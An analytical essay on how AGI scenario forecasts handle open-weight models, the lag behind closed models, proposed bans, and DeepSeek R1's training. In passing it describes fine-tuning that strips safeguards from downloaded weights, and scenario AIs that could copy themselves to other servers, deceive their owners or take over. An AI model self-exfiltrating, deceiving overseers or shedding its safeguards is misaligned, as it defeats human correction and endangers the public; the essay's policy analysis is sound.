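# Open-Weight Models and Fast Followers in AGI Scenario Forecasts

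## What open weights are and why a forecast must take a position on them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on servers that its developer or a licensed host controls, and outsiders can only send it requests and read the answers. Most detailed scenarios for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, follow one or two companies with closed models. The accuracy of such a scenario depends in part on how soon everyone else can get a model as good as the leader's.

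### Weights and access

A neural network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Training adjusts the weights, first until the network predicts text well and then until it follows instructions. Developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a leading model, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than a hundred experts. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model much as its developer does.

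Bengio and colleagues rank models by how much access outsiders have. Their scale starts with models that nobody outside the company can use, then moves through chat applications, programming interfaces (APIs, which let other software send requests to a model) and services for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data. All of these count as closed. Next come models with downloadable weights, and last are models that developers publish together with their training data and code. People often call anything with downloadable weights "open source", but the usual definition of that term also requires an account of the training data, and none of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes one. That omission matters to scientists who want to reproduce a model from scratch, but anyone who only wants to use or alter it needs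 just the weights.

Licences can forbid particular uses, but they are hard to enforce once the weights have been released. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition.

### Why nobody can take a release back

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterward. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) calls such releases "one-directional". This description deserves some trust because several contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights itself and has no reason to exaggerate the drawbacks.

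Suppose a closed model turns out to be good at helping people write malware. Its developer can block the accounts involved, add a filter or switch the model off, and the change reaches every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can ask hosting sites such as Hugging Face to delete the file. Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier for casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it and pass it on. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. The developer also has no record of what people ask the model to do, so it cannot notice abuse or trace it to a person.

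Precautions therefore have to come before the release. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.AI first had vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3, then offered wider access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues also want developers to accept a lower level of dangerous capability in an open release than in a closed one, and to measure what a skilled attacker could make the model do once they have the weights, which may be much more than it does as delivered.

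If a company publishes a model's weights in one month of a scenario, the capability remains available in every later month, whatever that company or its government decides about the next model. Officials who regret the release can't undo it by pressuring a single firm.

### How further training removes safeguards

Closed models usually have two kinds of protection. Training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate software on the developer's servers screens what users send and what the model returns. Someone who downloads an open model's weights gets the refusals without the screening software, and can remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of examples is enough and that an attacker can get the model to generate them. Attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge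 have fared little better, since researchers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which small, well-meant changes did this and standard evaluations often missed it.

How much this matters in practice is less settled. The largest open-weight models take expensive hardware and expertise to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But they add that one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it reported that versions it had fine-tuned for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability. That result is reassuring about models of that strength, but it is no guide to stronger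 ones.

The most durable defence so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite a result in which this prevented hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than safeguards added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. Users can still give the model the missing information in a document or through a search tool. Closed models are vulnerable too, since users find prompts that get round the safeguards, and a thief who copied the weights could do everything that a downloader of an open model can. But a closed developer can respond as long as the weights stay on its servers.

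Releasing weights is not always a mistake. Some research on the inner workings of models requires the weights. Organisations with sensitive data can run a model on their own premises, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt one to their needs. Tse and colleagues also count the spread of power beyond a few companies and countries among the benefits. Bengio and colleagues allow that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, but AGI forecasts are about models that are capable enough to be dangerous.

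### Fast followers

A fast follower is a developer that reaches the leader's earlier level of capability within months. It may keep its weights closed or publish them, and this choice matters more to everyone else than its speed. If the weights stay closed, only one more company has the capability, and a government could still, in principle, convene every company that has it. If the weights are published, anyone with suitable hardware, including slower companies, can run the model and build on it. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it.

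In December 2026 the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and some months behind the best public closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the strongest, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, about three months behind on 3 December, and the strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six. Barry's comparison for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap of six to seven months in hacking skills, with Z.AI's GLM-5.3 leading the open-weight models. These figures measure the lag behind the public frontier, the most capable models outsiders can use. The leading laboratories also have unreleased models, the internal frontier, and Raschka notes that they may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

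### How a scenario forecast is made

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of how AI development could go, meant to be plausible in its details. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published by a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, with its rivals three to nine months behind, from mid-2025 to the creation of AI far beyond human ability.

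The AI Futures Project team wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking "what would happen next". They started from the present and wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then built each later period on the one before until they reached an ending. They scrapped the text and started again many times until they had a story they found plausible. In the first finished version, the race between companies and countries continues to the end, with disastrous results. They then added a second branch from roughly the same premises to show a more hopeful outcome. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, more than a dozen tabletop exercises, in which participants play the companies and governments, informed the work, and hundreds of people reviewed the text.

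Readers easily mistake what such a story claims. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. On the main points, such as whether the AIs' goals would diverge from human ones, they wrote what they thought most likely. They considered many of the specifics improbable, and gave the particular goals that the AIs end up with perhaps 10 or 20 percent. Lifland also described a problem with this method. If an extraordinary event has a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month, a writer who always picks the most likely course for the month will never include it, yet over two years it is slightly more likely than not to happen at least once (1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.52).

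The AI Futures Project acknowledges other drawbacks of scenarios in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. A scenario follows one path, its readers cannot tell which details the conclusion depends on, and people tend to rate a future as more likely once they have pictured it vividly. As a check, the group recommends asking whether the scenario's world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing.

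*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, builds its scenarios by varying whether AI research by AI leads to rapid growth in capability and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. This makes the number of leaders an explicit assumption that readers can question. Some detailed scenarios are not predictions; the AI Futures Project calls its later *AI 2040* a recommendation.

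Takeoff is the period in which AI-driven research carries AI from roughly human level to far beyond it. In *AI 2027* it lasts about nine months. It starts in March 2027, when OpenBrain has an AI that does the work of its best programmers faster and more cheaply, and ends in December 2027, when the company has an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The authors thought a pace up to five times slower or faster was plausible, and they have since moved the start later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than their earlier model did.

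The AI R&D progress multiplier is the number of times faster a laboratory's algorithmic progress runs with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers only better methods, which Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from using more computing power and continues at its normal rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold. The multiplier is also a relative speed, so if human researchers would have exhausted the possible improvements in five to ten years, a laboratory with a multiplier of 100 would exhaust them in 18 to 37 days. A lag of a few months therefore represents much more algorithmic progress during takeoff than before it.

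A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The outcome of many scenarios depends on whether the leading company, its government or the AI itself gains one.

### The assumption under a one-leader story

Any scenario with a single leader depends on an assumption, even if unstated, about how soon others will get the same capability. When OpenBrain considers slowing down to check that its AI is safe, what it loses by waiting depends on how close its competitors are. When it withholds a model that could help terrorists, this protects the public only until someone publishes an equivalent.

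Some forecasters expect open models to lag far behind closed ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted "far more divergence ahead" in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He reasoned that leading labs were making nearly all algorithmic progress and had stopped publishing it. Others see the gap closing. *It Is Untenable*, a 2025 essay about the absence of open models from scenarios such as *AI 2027*, counters his prediction with an Epoch AI estimate that open models were only about a year behind. It adds that the risks of open models, including loss of control, are harder to mitigate even if the lag persists. By contrast, Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

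Some forecasters say nothing, or nearly nothing, about open weights. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention an open-weight model once, in early 2026, when it catches up with an OpenBrain model that the company promptly replaces with a better one. This is a reasonable choice if the lag is long enough, since a scenario has to leave most of the world out, and if takeoff lasts nine months while open models are a year behind, they may never matter before the story ends. But readers can check that assumption only if the forecasters state the lag. The group's own equilibrium test is another reason to state it. Several companies were publishing strong models in 2026 for reasons of their own, and a writer who leaves them out of the chapters on 2027 should explain what made them stop, or why their models no longer mattered.

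## How the main scenarios treat open-weight models

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the clearest early forecast about open weights in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought that year's open models were pretty good. Several companies had good models too, and their quality depended mostly on how much money each company had raised and how many chips it had. One would expect this if all developers knew roughly the same methods and differed only in budget.

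Aschenbrenner expected the gaps between laboratories, between countries, and between closed and open models to widen within a couple of years. The leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances in algorithms, and he thought universities contributed too little to make up for this. A developer with an older method needs more computing power to get the same result, so each unpublished improvement makes keeping up more expensive.

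The couple of years that Aschenbrenner gave for his forecast ended in mid-2026. Epoch AI's estimate of a year's lag in 2025 and Raschka's of three months in December 2026 rest on different methods, but neither shows the divergence he predicted. He may have been right that the laboratories were keeping their methods to themselves, but he was wrong to assume that outsiders would then go without. Outsiders can also learn from a rival's products, hire its staff or find the same idea themselves. His forecast could still hold for the laboratories' unreleased models, which Raschka's comparison leaves out.

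Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) takes no position on open-weight models. Andrew Dickson, whose essay *It Is Untenable* (2025) faults scenario writers for neglecting the subject, found no mention of open source or open models in it. He thinks this is typical of the genre, which focuses on either an arms race between states or a leading laboratory trying to align its own most powerful model. A scenario set mostly on one company's servers can leave out the models everyone else can download. Those models still affect the outcome, because an AI attempting a takeover would face different opposition, and have different potential allies, in a world full of slightly weaker AIs than in one where it had no near rivals.

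Dickson criticizes scenario writers for not explaining either why developers would stop publishing weights or how governments would make them stop soon enough to matter. He does not oppose open models or want governments to regulate them yet.

### The one open-weight model in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes an open-weight model once. In late 2025 of the scenario, the best model that OpenBrain sells is Agent-0, which it trained with 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, about fifty times as many as GPT-4 took. By early 2026, several rivals have released models that match or beat Agent-0, including one with open weights. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, which it finished training in late 2025 and has since used to speed up its algorithmic progress by 50 percent.

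AI 2027 never states a lag for open models, but its dates imply one. According to a footnote on the release of Agent-1, real companies will probably release models more often than every eight months, which is evidently the gap between Agent-0 and Agent-1 in the simplified story. The open-weight model catches up with Agent-0 within that gap, so it is less than eight months behind the public frontier. It is further behind the internal frontier, since OpenBrain already has Agent-1 by then.

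Dickson missed this passage. He wrote that *AI 2027* uses the term "open source" once, as something activists talk about, and never mentions open models. He is right about the activists, who talk about universal basic income and open source in October 2027 of the slowdown ending, after the public learns that OpenBrain's AI may be working against its makers. But the scenario also mentions an "open-weights model" once, in the sentence about early 2026, and a search for "open source" or "open model" would not find that phrase.

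His larger point still holds after the correction. The story gives the model no name, maker or users, and its only effect is to help prompt OpenBrain's next release. No other open-weight model appears in the remaining four years. The authors' notes and asides mention real open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as examples of a training technique or as evidence of how well Chinese developers do with few chips, but nobody in the story downloads one.

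Competitors gain on OpenBrain twice more, and each time it pulls ahead again by selling a model it had in reserve. In late 2026 they seem to be drawing level when OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1 and is easier to fine-tune. In July 2027 the trailing American companies release models close to what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds with Agent-3-mini, which is better than a typical OpenBrain employee and ten times cheaper than the full Agent-3.

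Low prices and easy fine-tuning are also two of the main attractions of open weights, so OpenBrain's cheap models give businesses less reason to use open-weight models. This is the closest the story comes to a commercial explanation for their disappearance, although the authors do not offer it as one. It would not apply to people who want a model without safeguards or who do not trust an American company with their data, because a cheaper service on OpenBrain's servers would not meet those needs.

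### Where the other publishers go

The best open-weight models of 2026 are mostly Chinese, so what happens to China's companies in *AI 2027* matters a great deal for open-weight models. *AI 2027* uses a fictional company, DeepCent, to represent China's leading developer, and names DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba as the real companies it stands for. DeepSeek and Alibaba were publishing weights when the scenario came out.

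In the scenario, the Chinese government starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. The companies first share ideas, and by the end of the year they are sharing model weights with one another. More than 80 percent of China's new AI chips go to a guarded site at a nuclear power plant, where the leading researchers will eventually live and work. By February 2027, the government has cut the site off from outside networks.

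A secret state project would have little reason to post its weights on the internet, so the story contains a plausible cause for Chinese open releases to dry up around the end of 2026. Readers have to infer this, because the authors never mention the releases or their end. In fact, several Chinese companies were still publishing strong models in December 2026.

Only one of the story's two endings covers what happens to the American companies. In the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of the five leading competitors in November 2027. Most of their computing power goes to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20 to 50 percent. A month later the government requires every chip to carry tamper-resistant controls, including location tracking. After that, no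 American company is left that could train and publish a near-frontier model.

In the race ending, officials plan such a takeover only as a contingency. The trailing American companies are about six months behind in July 2027, and the narrative doesn't cover them after that. Nothing described in this ending would prevent one of them from publishing its weights.

If one of OpenBrain's trailing competitors in AI 2027 had released its model's weights in July 2027, anyone with enough hardware could have run something close to what OpenBrain had in January, when it was training Agent-2. Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and the company's safety team finds that it might be able to copy itself onto other servers and survive there. OpenBrain decides not to release it, and China considers it valuable enough to steal. AI 2027 estimates that even the older Agent-1 would make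 a thief's research almost 50 percent faster. A lab that downloaded an equivalent model would get a similar benefit without stealing anything, if it had the chips.

This variation keeps the authors' six-month lag and changes only one company's decision about its weights. The companies may well have decided to stay closed. They have products to sell, and publishing a model that could alarm officials would be odd in the same month that they are asking the government to slow OpenBrain down. But a company that has lost the competition for customers might also publish to hurt the winner. The plot of the second half of 2027 depends on these choices, which the authors don't discuss.

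### Why the authors left them out

Kokotajlo replied to Dickson in the comments under the essay, saying that the team had thought about open models a little but had very limited space. He guessed that some minor laboratory might publish an equivalent of the February 2027 model sometime in 2028, but said this was far from guaranteed, given the obvious risks and everything else that would be going on by then.

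That guess implies a lag of eleven to twenty-two months, compared with less than eight months for the open-weight model of early 2026. The lag can grow like this if the leader's research accelerates and everyone else's does not. Aschenbrenner expected secrecy to open the gap, whereas in *AI 2027* the gap comes from using better models to do better research, and would open even if OpenBrain's competitors knew most of its methods.

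Kokotajlo then argued that an open model this far behind would hardly matter, because OpenBrain's superintelligent AIs would already be at work in the economy and the military. They could find any group misusing the model and limit the damage if they failed. He thought that in the race ending, OpenBrain would realistically strike first against rivals that posed a real threat, but that probably no rival would pose one, so the subject did not seem worth the space. He said he was not confident in this and encouraged Dickson to write a scenario of his own.

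The exchange shows that the authors left open models out on purpose. Kokotajlo acknowledged, when Dickson pressed him, that this choice depends heavily on the speed of takeoff. At the slowest pace the authors considered plausible, the nine-month takeoff would last almost four years, and an open model a year or two behind would appear long before it ended.

Dickson also pointed out that OpenBrain's own staff worry about losing control of their models in 2026 and 2027. With a one-year lag, the public would be running models with the same abilities in 2027 and 2028, some without any safeguards and some for owners who want the AI to act on its own. Dickson could not see how an AI that terrifies experts one year could be too unimportant to mention the next.

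Kokotajlo's answer is coherent, because a danger shrinks as the defences against it improve. But it depends on superintelligent defenders existing and protecting people. In the race ending, those defenders are copies of Agent-5, which is deceiving its owners and will help to kill nearly everyone. Agent-5 would probably still suppress rival AIs for its own reasons, so the open models might remain unimportant even though people would not be protected.

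Dickson also pointed out that slowing down makes the problem worse. If governments hold back the leading companies for safety, the world spends longer with dangerous open models and without the superintelligent AIs that are supposed to police them. This adds little danger in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain loses only a few months and has superintelligence by April 2028, but a ten-year slowdown would add much more.

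### Treating openness as a variable

Forecasters who don't know whether open-weight models will stay near the frontier can write several scenarios instead of one. *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (Centre for Future Generations, 2025) contains five, which vary in the openness, speed and centralisation of advanced AI.

The number of developers matters because only one of them has to be willing to publish its weights. If a single company or state controls advanced AI, the rest of the world gets the weights only if that owner releases them. If ten developers are close to the frontier, any one of them can publish even if the other nine don't. Writers who assume a single leader therefore largely decide whether open weights will be available, perhaps without realizing it.

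The think tank's scenarios are more neutral about this trend than its report on open-weight models, in which Özcan and colleagues write that these models are rapidly closing the performance gap with closed ones. If they are right, the scenarios with several competing developers and widely available weights deserve more attention than those with one dominant actor, at least until governments intervene.

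### A ban in AI 2040, and whether the plan needs it

Governments do intervene in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The project expects that without decisive action someone would create superintelligence in 2030, and in the plan the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. The plan bans further advanced open-weight models, but this is a recommendation, not a forecast that open releases will end. Scott Alexander, who collaborates with the project, reports in his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* that Kokotajlo sees the plan as a minimum standard that other AI policy proposals ought to meet.

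In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under a regime called Total Research Transparency, which requires frontier companies to open-source their algorithms. Governments can then see one another's AI research and, as *Total research transparency would be nice* explains, discuss anything they dislike and perhaps agree to ban it.

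Plan A would therefore publish the methods and keep the weights closed. This is nearly the opposite of practice in 2026, when developers of open-weight models release the weights but usually not the training data. The plan would also remove the cause of the divergence Aschenbrenner describes, because no laboratory could get ahead by hiding its algorithms. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo about the plan, say it is meant to spread the power of AI widely. It would do so by letting more companies in more countries build frontier models, which individuals would use on someone else's servers.

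A ban fits the rest of the plan for three reasons. The governments' power over AI comes from knowing where the chips are and what they are doing, and a downloaded model can run on a chip that no inspector knows about. The plan also requires publicly released AIs to be bad at AI research. The developer of a closed model can enforce that, but the owner of an open-weight copy could train the missing skill back in. With superintelligence ten years further off, the plan also can't rely on the argument Kokotajlo gave Dickson, that superintelligent AIs will arrive quickly enough to make open models harmless.

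Kokotajlo and colleagues had already considered a related problem in an appendix to *AI 2027* on how two countries could verify an agreement. They assumed that each side would hide some computing power, and estimated that a secret cluster with 5 percent of the earlier computing power would do research about 5 percent as fast. They thought this might be acceptable for a short time but would eventually favour whichever side was better at smuggling and spying. An advanced open-weight model would give such projects a strong starting point that they did not have to train, and the advantage could add up over ten years.

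The sharpest criticism of the ban concerns privacy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that once people can't run an advanced model on their own machines, they can only use AI on computers that governments monitor. Under the plan, optical taps on data centres make AI traffic physically accessible to governments as readable text. The critique expects almost everything important to pass through AI by then, including business decisions, engineering and political campaigns, and compares this to giving the government access to every file on your computer.

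The plan includes some protection through zero data retention, which means that the company running the model does not store what users send it. But the critic notes that the plan caps this protection tightly. Consumers worldwide would share the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips with zero retention, and up to 100 million more with a weaker, probabilistic version. Computing with neither protection could reach 100 billion H100 equivalents. If the world used all three allowances in full, zero retention would cover about one millionth of the total, and the weaker version about a thousandth. Only comparatively weak AIs could run with zero retention.

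The critic also doubts that the protection would last. Plan A has an elaborate mechanism to stop the United States or China from leaving the agreement, in which each could destroy the other's chips but would lose its own. It has nothing similar to make either government keep its promise about privacy, and either could drop that promise without affecting the rest of the agreement. Another commenter argues more generally that for any plan that spreads power, there is a similar plan that leaves more of it with the governments and companies carrying it out, and that they would always have reason to choose that one.

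Open weights would remedy this, because an organisation that runs a model on its own premises does not have to trust a company or a government to delete its data. A ban removes that option just when, in the scenario, people would be using AI for far more of their lives.

One of the plan's authors replied that Plan A would still work OK without the ban and with a much larger share of private use, and asked whether those changes would satisfy the critic. The author argued that government surveillance would be worse under most rival proposals, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would see less of how it was trained or regulated. The only exception the author made was for Plan S. The author accepted that governments might start on Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version, but thought the same objection applied to the rival plans.

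Dropping the ban is a significant concession, because the plan must then rest mainly on controlling chips and keeping research public. These measures may be enough to stop a secret race to superintelligence, since training a new frontier model takes a huge number of chips, but they do much less about models that are already public. A commenter under Dickson's essay cites a case in which $4,500 of extra training made a tiny open model competitive with frontier models at school mathematics. That result covered one narrow skill, but it suggests that some modifications need so little computing power that inspectors looking for giant data centres would not notice them.

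The reply also leaves out how capable an open-weight model could be before releasing it became unacceptable, which is the main thing a government would want to know over a ten-year slowdown. The author explained that "would still work" meant the plan would be better than the alternatives proposed so far, which is a weaker claim than saying it would be as safe without the ban as with it.

The ban would also achieve little unless China signed, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The critic puts the American lead at perhaps eight months, doubts that it will necessarily grow, and thinks China may not feel threatened enough to accept such an invasive agreement. The author who replied agreed that China would have much less reason to want a deal if it had caught up, or if it didn't realise how dangerous a gap of a few months could be, though the United States would then have more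 reason to want one. A country that expects to win through open releases would be especially reluctant to sign.

The plan also calls for policymakers to limit how far the models companies use internally can get ahead of the ones they sell, an idea the critic welcomes. If governments adopted both measures, paying customers would be closer to companies' best internal models than they are now, and people who run their own models would fall steadily further behind the best models on sale.

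### Open releases as a result of China's small lag

In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own pair of scenarios for 2028. It treats open weights mainly as a factor that makes Chinese progress more dangerous. Chinese laboratories often release the weights of models that could serve military or criminal purposes, and any state or group can then remove the safeguards and use the models for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

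In the first scenario, democracies have a commanding lead in the quality, adoption and worldwide distribution of AI. Anthropic believes China has stayed close behind because its companies evade American export controls on chips and use distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the United States and its allies act against both practices, Anthropic thinks they may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

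Both remedies would slow Chinese developers without stopping them from publishing models. Those models would still spread to everyone, but they would be a year or two behind the frontier instead of a few months. Anthropic thus treats as a policy goal a gap that Aschenbrenner expected without any new policy. The gap would also be similar to the one that Kokotajlo's comments imply for 2028.

Even if the remedies worked perfectly, a long Chinese lag would not by itself mean a long lag for open weights. Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind the frontier in December 2026, and neither chip controls nor a crackdown on Chinese distillation would apply to it. If China fell 18 months behind and Amazon stayed six months behind, the open-weight lag would be six months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting open weights because it sells access to closed models and competes with free ones,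 but Tse and colleagues describe the same problem with removable safeguards.

| Scenario | Date | Assumed lag | Role of open weights | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | 2024 | Growing over the next couple of years | Good in 2024, then falling behind | Leading laboratories make nearly all algorithmic progress and no longer publish it |
| Clymer, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* | 2025 | None | None, according to Dickson | None |
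| Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Rivals 3 to 9 months behind; the open-weight model less than 8 months behind in early 2026 | One unnamed model, which helps prompt the release of Agent-1 | None in the scenario; Kokotajlo later cited lack of space and the speed of takeoff |
| Centre for Future Generations, *Advanced AI Possible Futures* | 2025 | Varies by scenario | Varies by scenario | Openness depends on the speed of progress and on centralisation |
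| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040: Plan A* | July 2026 | A significant American lead over China in 2029 | Governments ban further advanced models | The ban keeps advanced AI on monitored computers, though an author says the plan would work without it |
| Anthropic, scenarios for 2028 | 2026 | China close behind now; 12 to 24 months if the US and its allies act | Chinese releases spread dangerous abilities | Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards |

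## DeepSeek R1 and what it did to the assumption of a long lag

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its model o1. It was the first widely available reasoning model, meaning one that works through a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI kept the training method secret and did not show users the full chain of thought. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 under the MIT License, which allows almost any use. R1 did about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming contests.

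The episode is a good test of Aschenbrenner's forecast that secrecy would leave open models behind, because he had guessed the technique. In *Situational Awareness*, he suggested that "a small amount of RL" (reinforcement learning, or training by trial, error and reward) might teach a model to notice and correct its own errors. He expected the leading laboratories to bet heavily on such methods and keep the results private. He was right about the method, but that leaves open how long a laboratory could keep it private.

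### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and published in December 2024. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, a design called mixture of experts that saves a lot of computing. A base model like this can continue a text plausibly but has not been trained to answer questions.

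Developers usually then train the model to imitate solutions written by people. DeepSeek's researchers skipped this step at first because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. As they describe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), they gave V3-Base problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions and programming tasks that come with tests. Regardless of how it reasoned, the model earned one reward for a correct answer and another, of equal weight, for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format.

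Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the model's attempts with one another. The model writes 16 answers to a question, and each answer gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and only correctness counts. The mean reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, within limits that stop any single update from changing the model too much. An older algorithm needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward, but GRPO does not. If the model always or never gets a question right, every answer earns the same reward and the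 model learns nothing from it, so the developer needs a large supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. Over 10,400 training steps, it made about 5.3 million attempts at problems, and its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also became much longer, and it checked its own work more and more often, though nobody had given it examples of this behaviour. Late in training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more.

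R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, and the model did poorly at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in several further stages, which *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes. The researchers began again from V3-Base and fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, which made the model much better at following instructions but left its AIME score at 59.0, well below R1-Zero's. A round of reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language, raised the score to 74.0. They then generated many answers, kept the good ones and fine-tuned the model on them along with ordinary material such as writing tasks, which raised the score to 78.1.

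In the last round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also used other models to score R1's replies for helpfulness and safety. It used these scores for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because with more training a model can learn to exploit weaknesses in the scoring models. R1's AIME score barely changed, ending at 79.8, but its score on Arena-Hard, a test of general requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3.

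DeepSeek could not easily use o1 from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from official reports, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Gaps of about a point between R1's scores and o1's therefore mean little.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | Contest mathematics | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
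| GPQA Diamond (%) | Graduate-level science | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces (rating) | Programming contests | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | Fixing faults in real software | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider Polyglot (%) | Editing code in several languages | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (%) | Recall of obscure facts | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

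R1 equalled o1 in contest mathematics and came close in contest programming. It trailed by four points in science and by more in code editing and factual recall. R1-Zero had matched o1 in science before any later refinement, which suggests that trial and error on checkable problems produced most of the reasoning skill.

DeepSeek's researchers had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests take too long to run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model without this kind of reasoning training, scored 50.8 on SWE-bench Verified, slightly above both R1 and o1. R1 did match o1, but mainly on puzzles with checkable answers. The researchers had also removed text that matched test questions from the training data, though they acknowledge that paraphrases may remain. On 24 January, R1 also shared first place with o1 and a Google model in a style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot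 Arena, where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them.

### How long it took to catch up

The 130 days are the gap between the two releases, but DeepSeek had the capability before it released R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published in December, describes using a model from the R1 series to teach V3 some of its reasoning. DeepSeek therefore had a working reasoning model internally little more than three months after o1-preview came out. The version of o1 in the table is dated 17 December, only five weeks before R1's release.

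Computing took little of this time. The R1-Zero run lasted about 198 hours on 512 chips and the R1 run about 80 hours, less than 12 days in all. Training V3 had taken a little under two months, and DeepSeek first tried the reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Most of the lag was the time it needed to obtain a strong base model and work out the recipe. DeepSeek then published both, which saved everyone else that time.

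### What the cost figures leave out

R1 is known for two cost figures, which are real calculations but easy to misread. DeepSeek reported that V3 had cost $5.576 million, and in September 2025 it added that R1 had cost $294,000.

The figure for V3 is chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek used 2.788 million hours, nearly all of them for the main training run, on Nvidia's H800, a chip that American export rules allowed into China until October 2023. DeepSeek's researchers say the total excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also seems to exclude training the R1-series model that served as V3's teacher, since DeepSeek lists only 5,000 hours for V3's final training stage and R1-Zero alone took 101,000.

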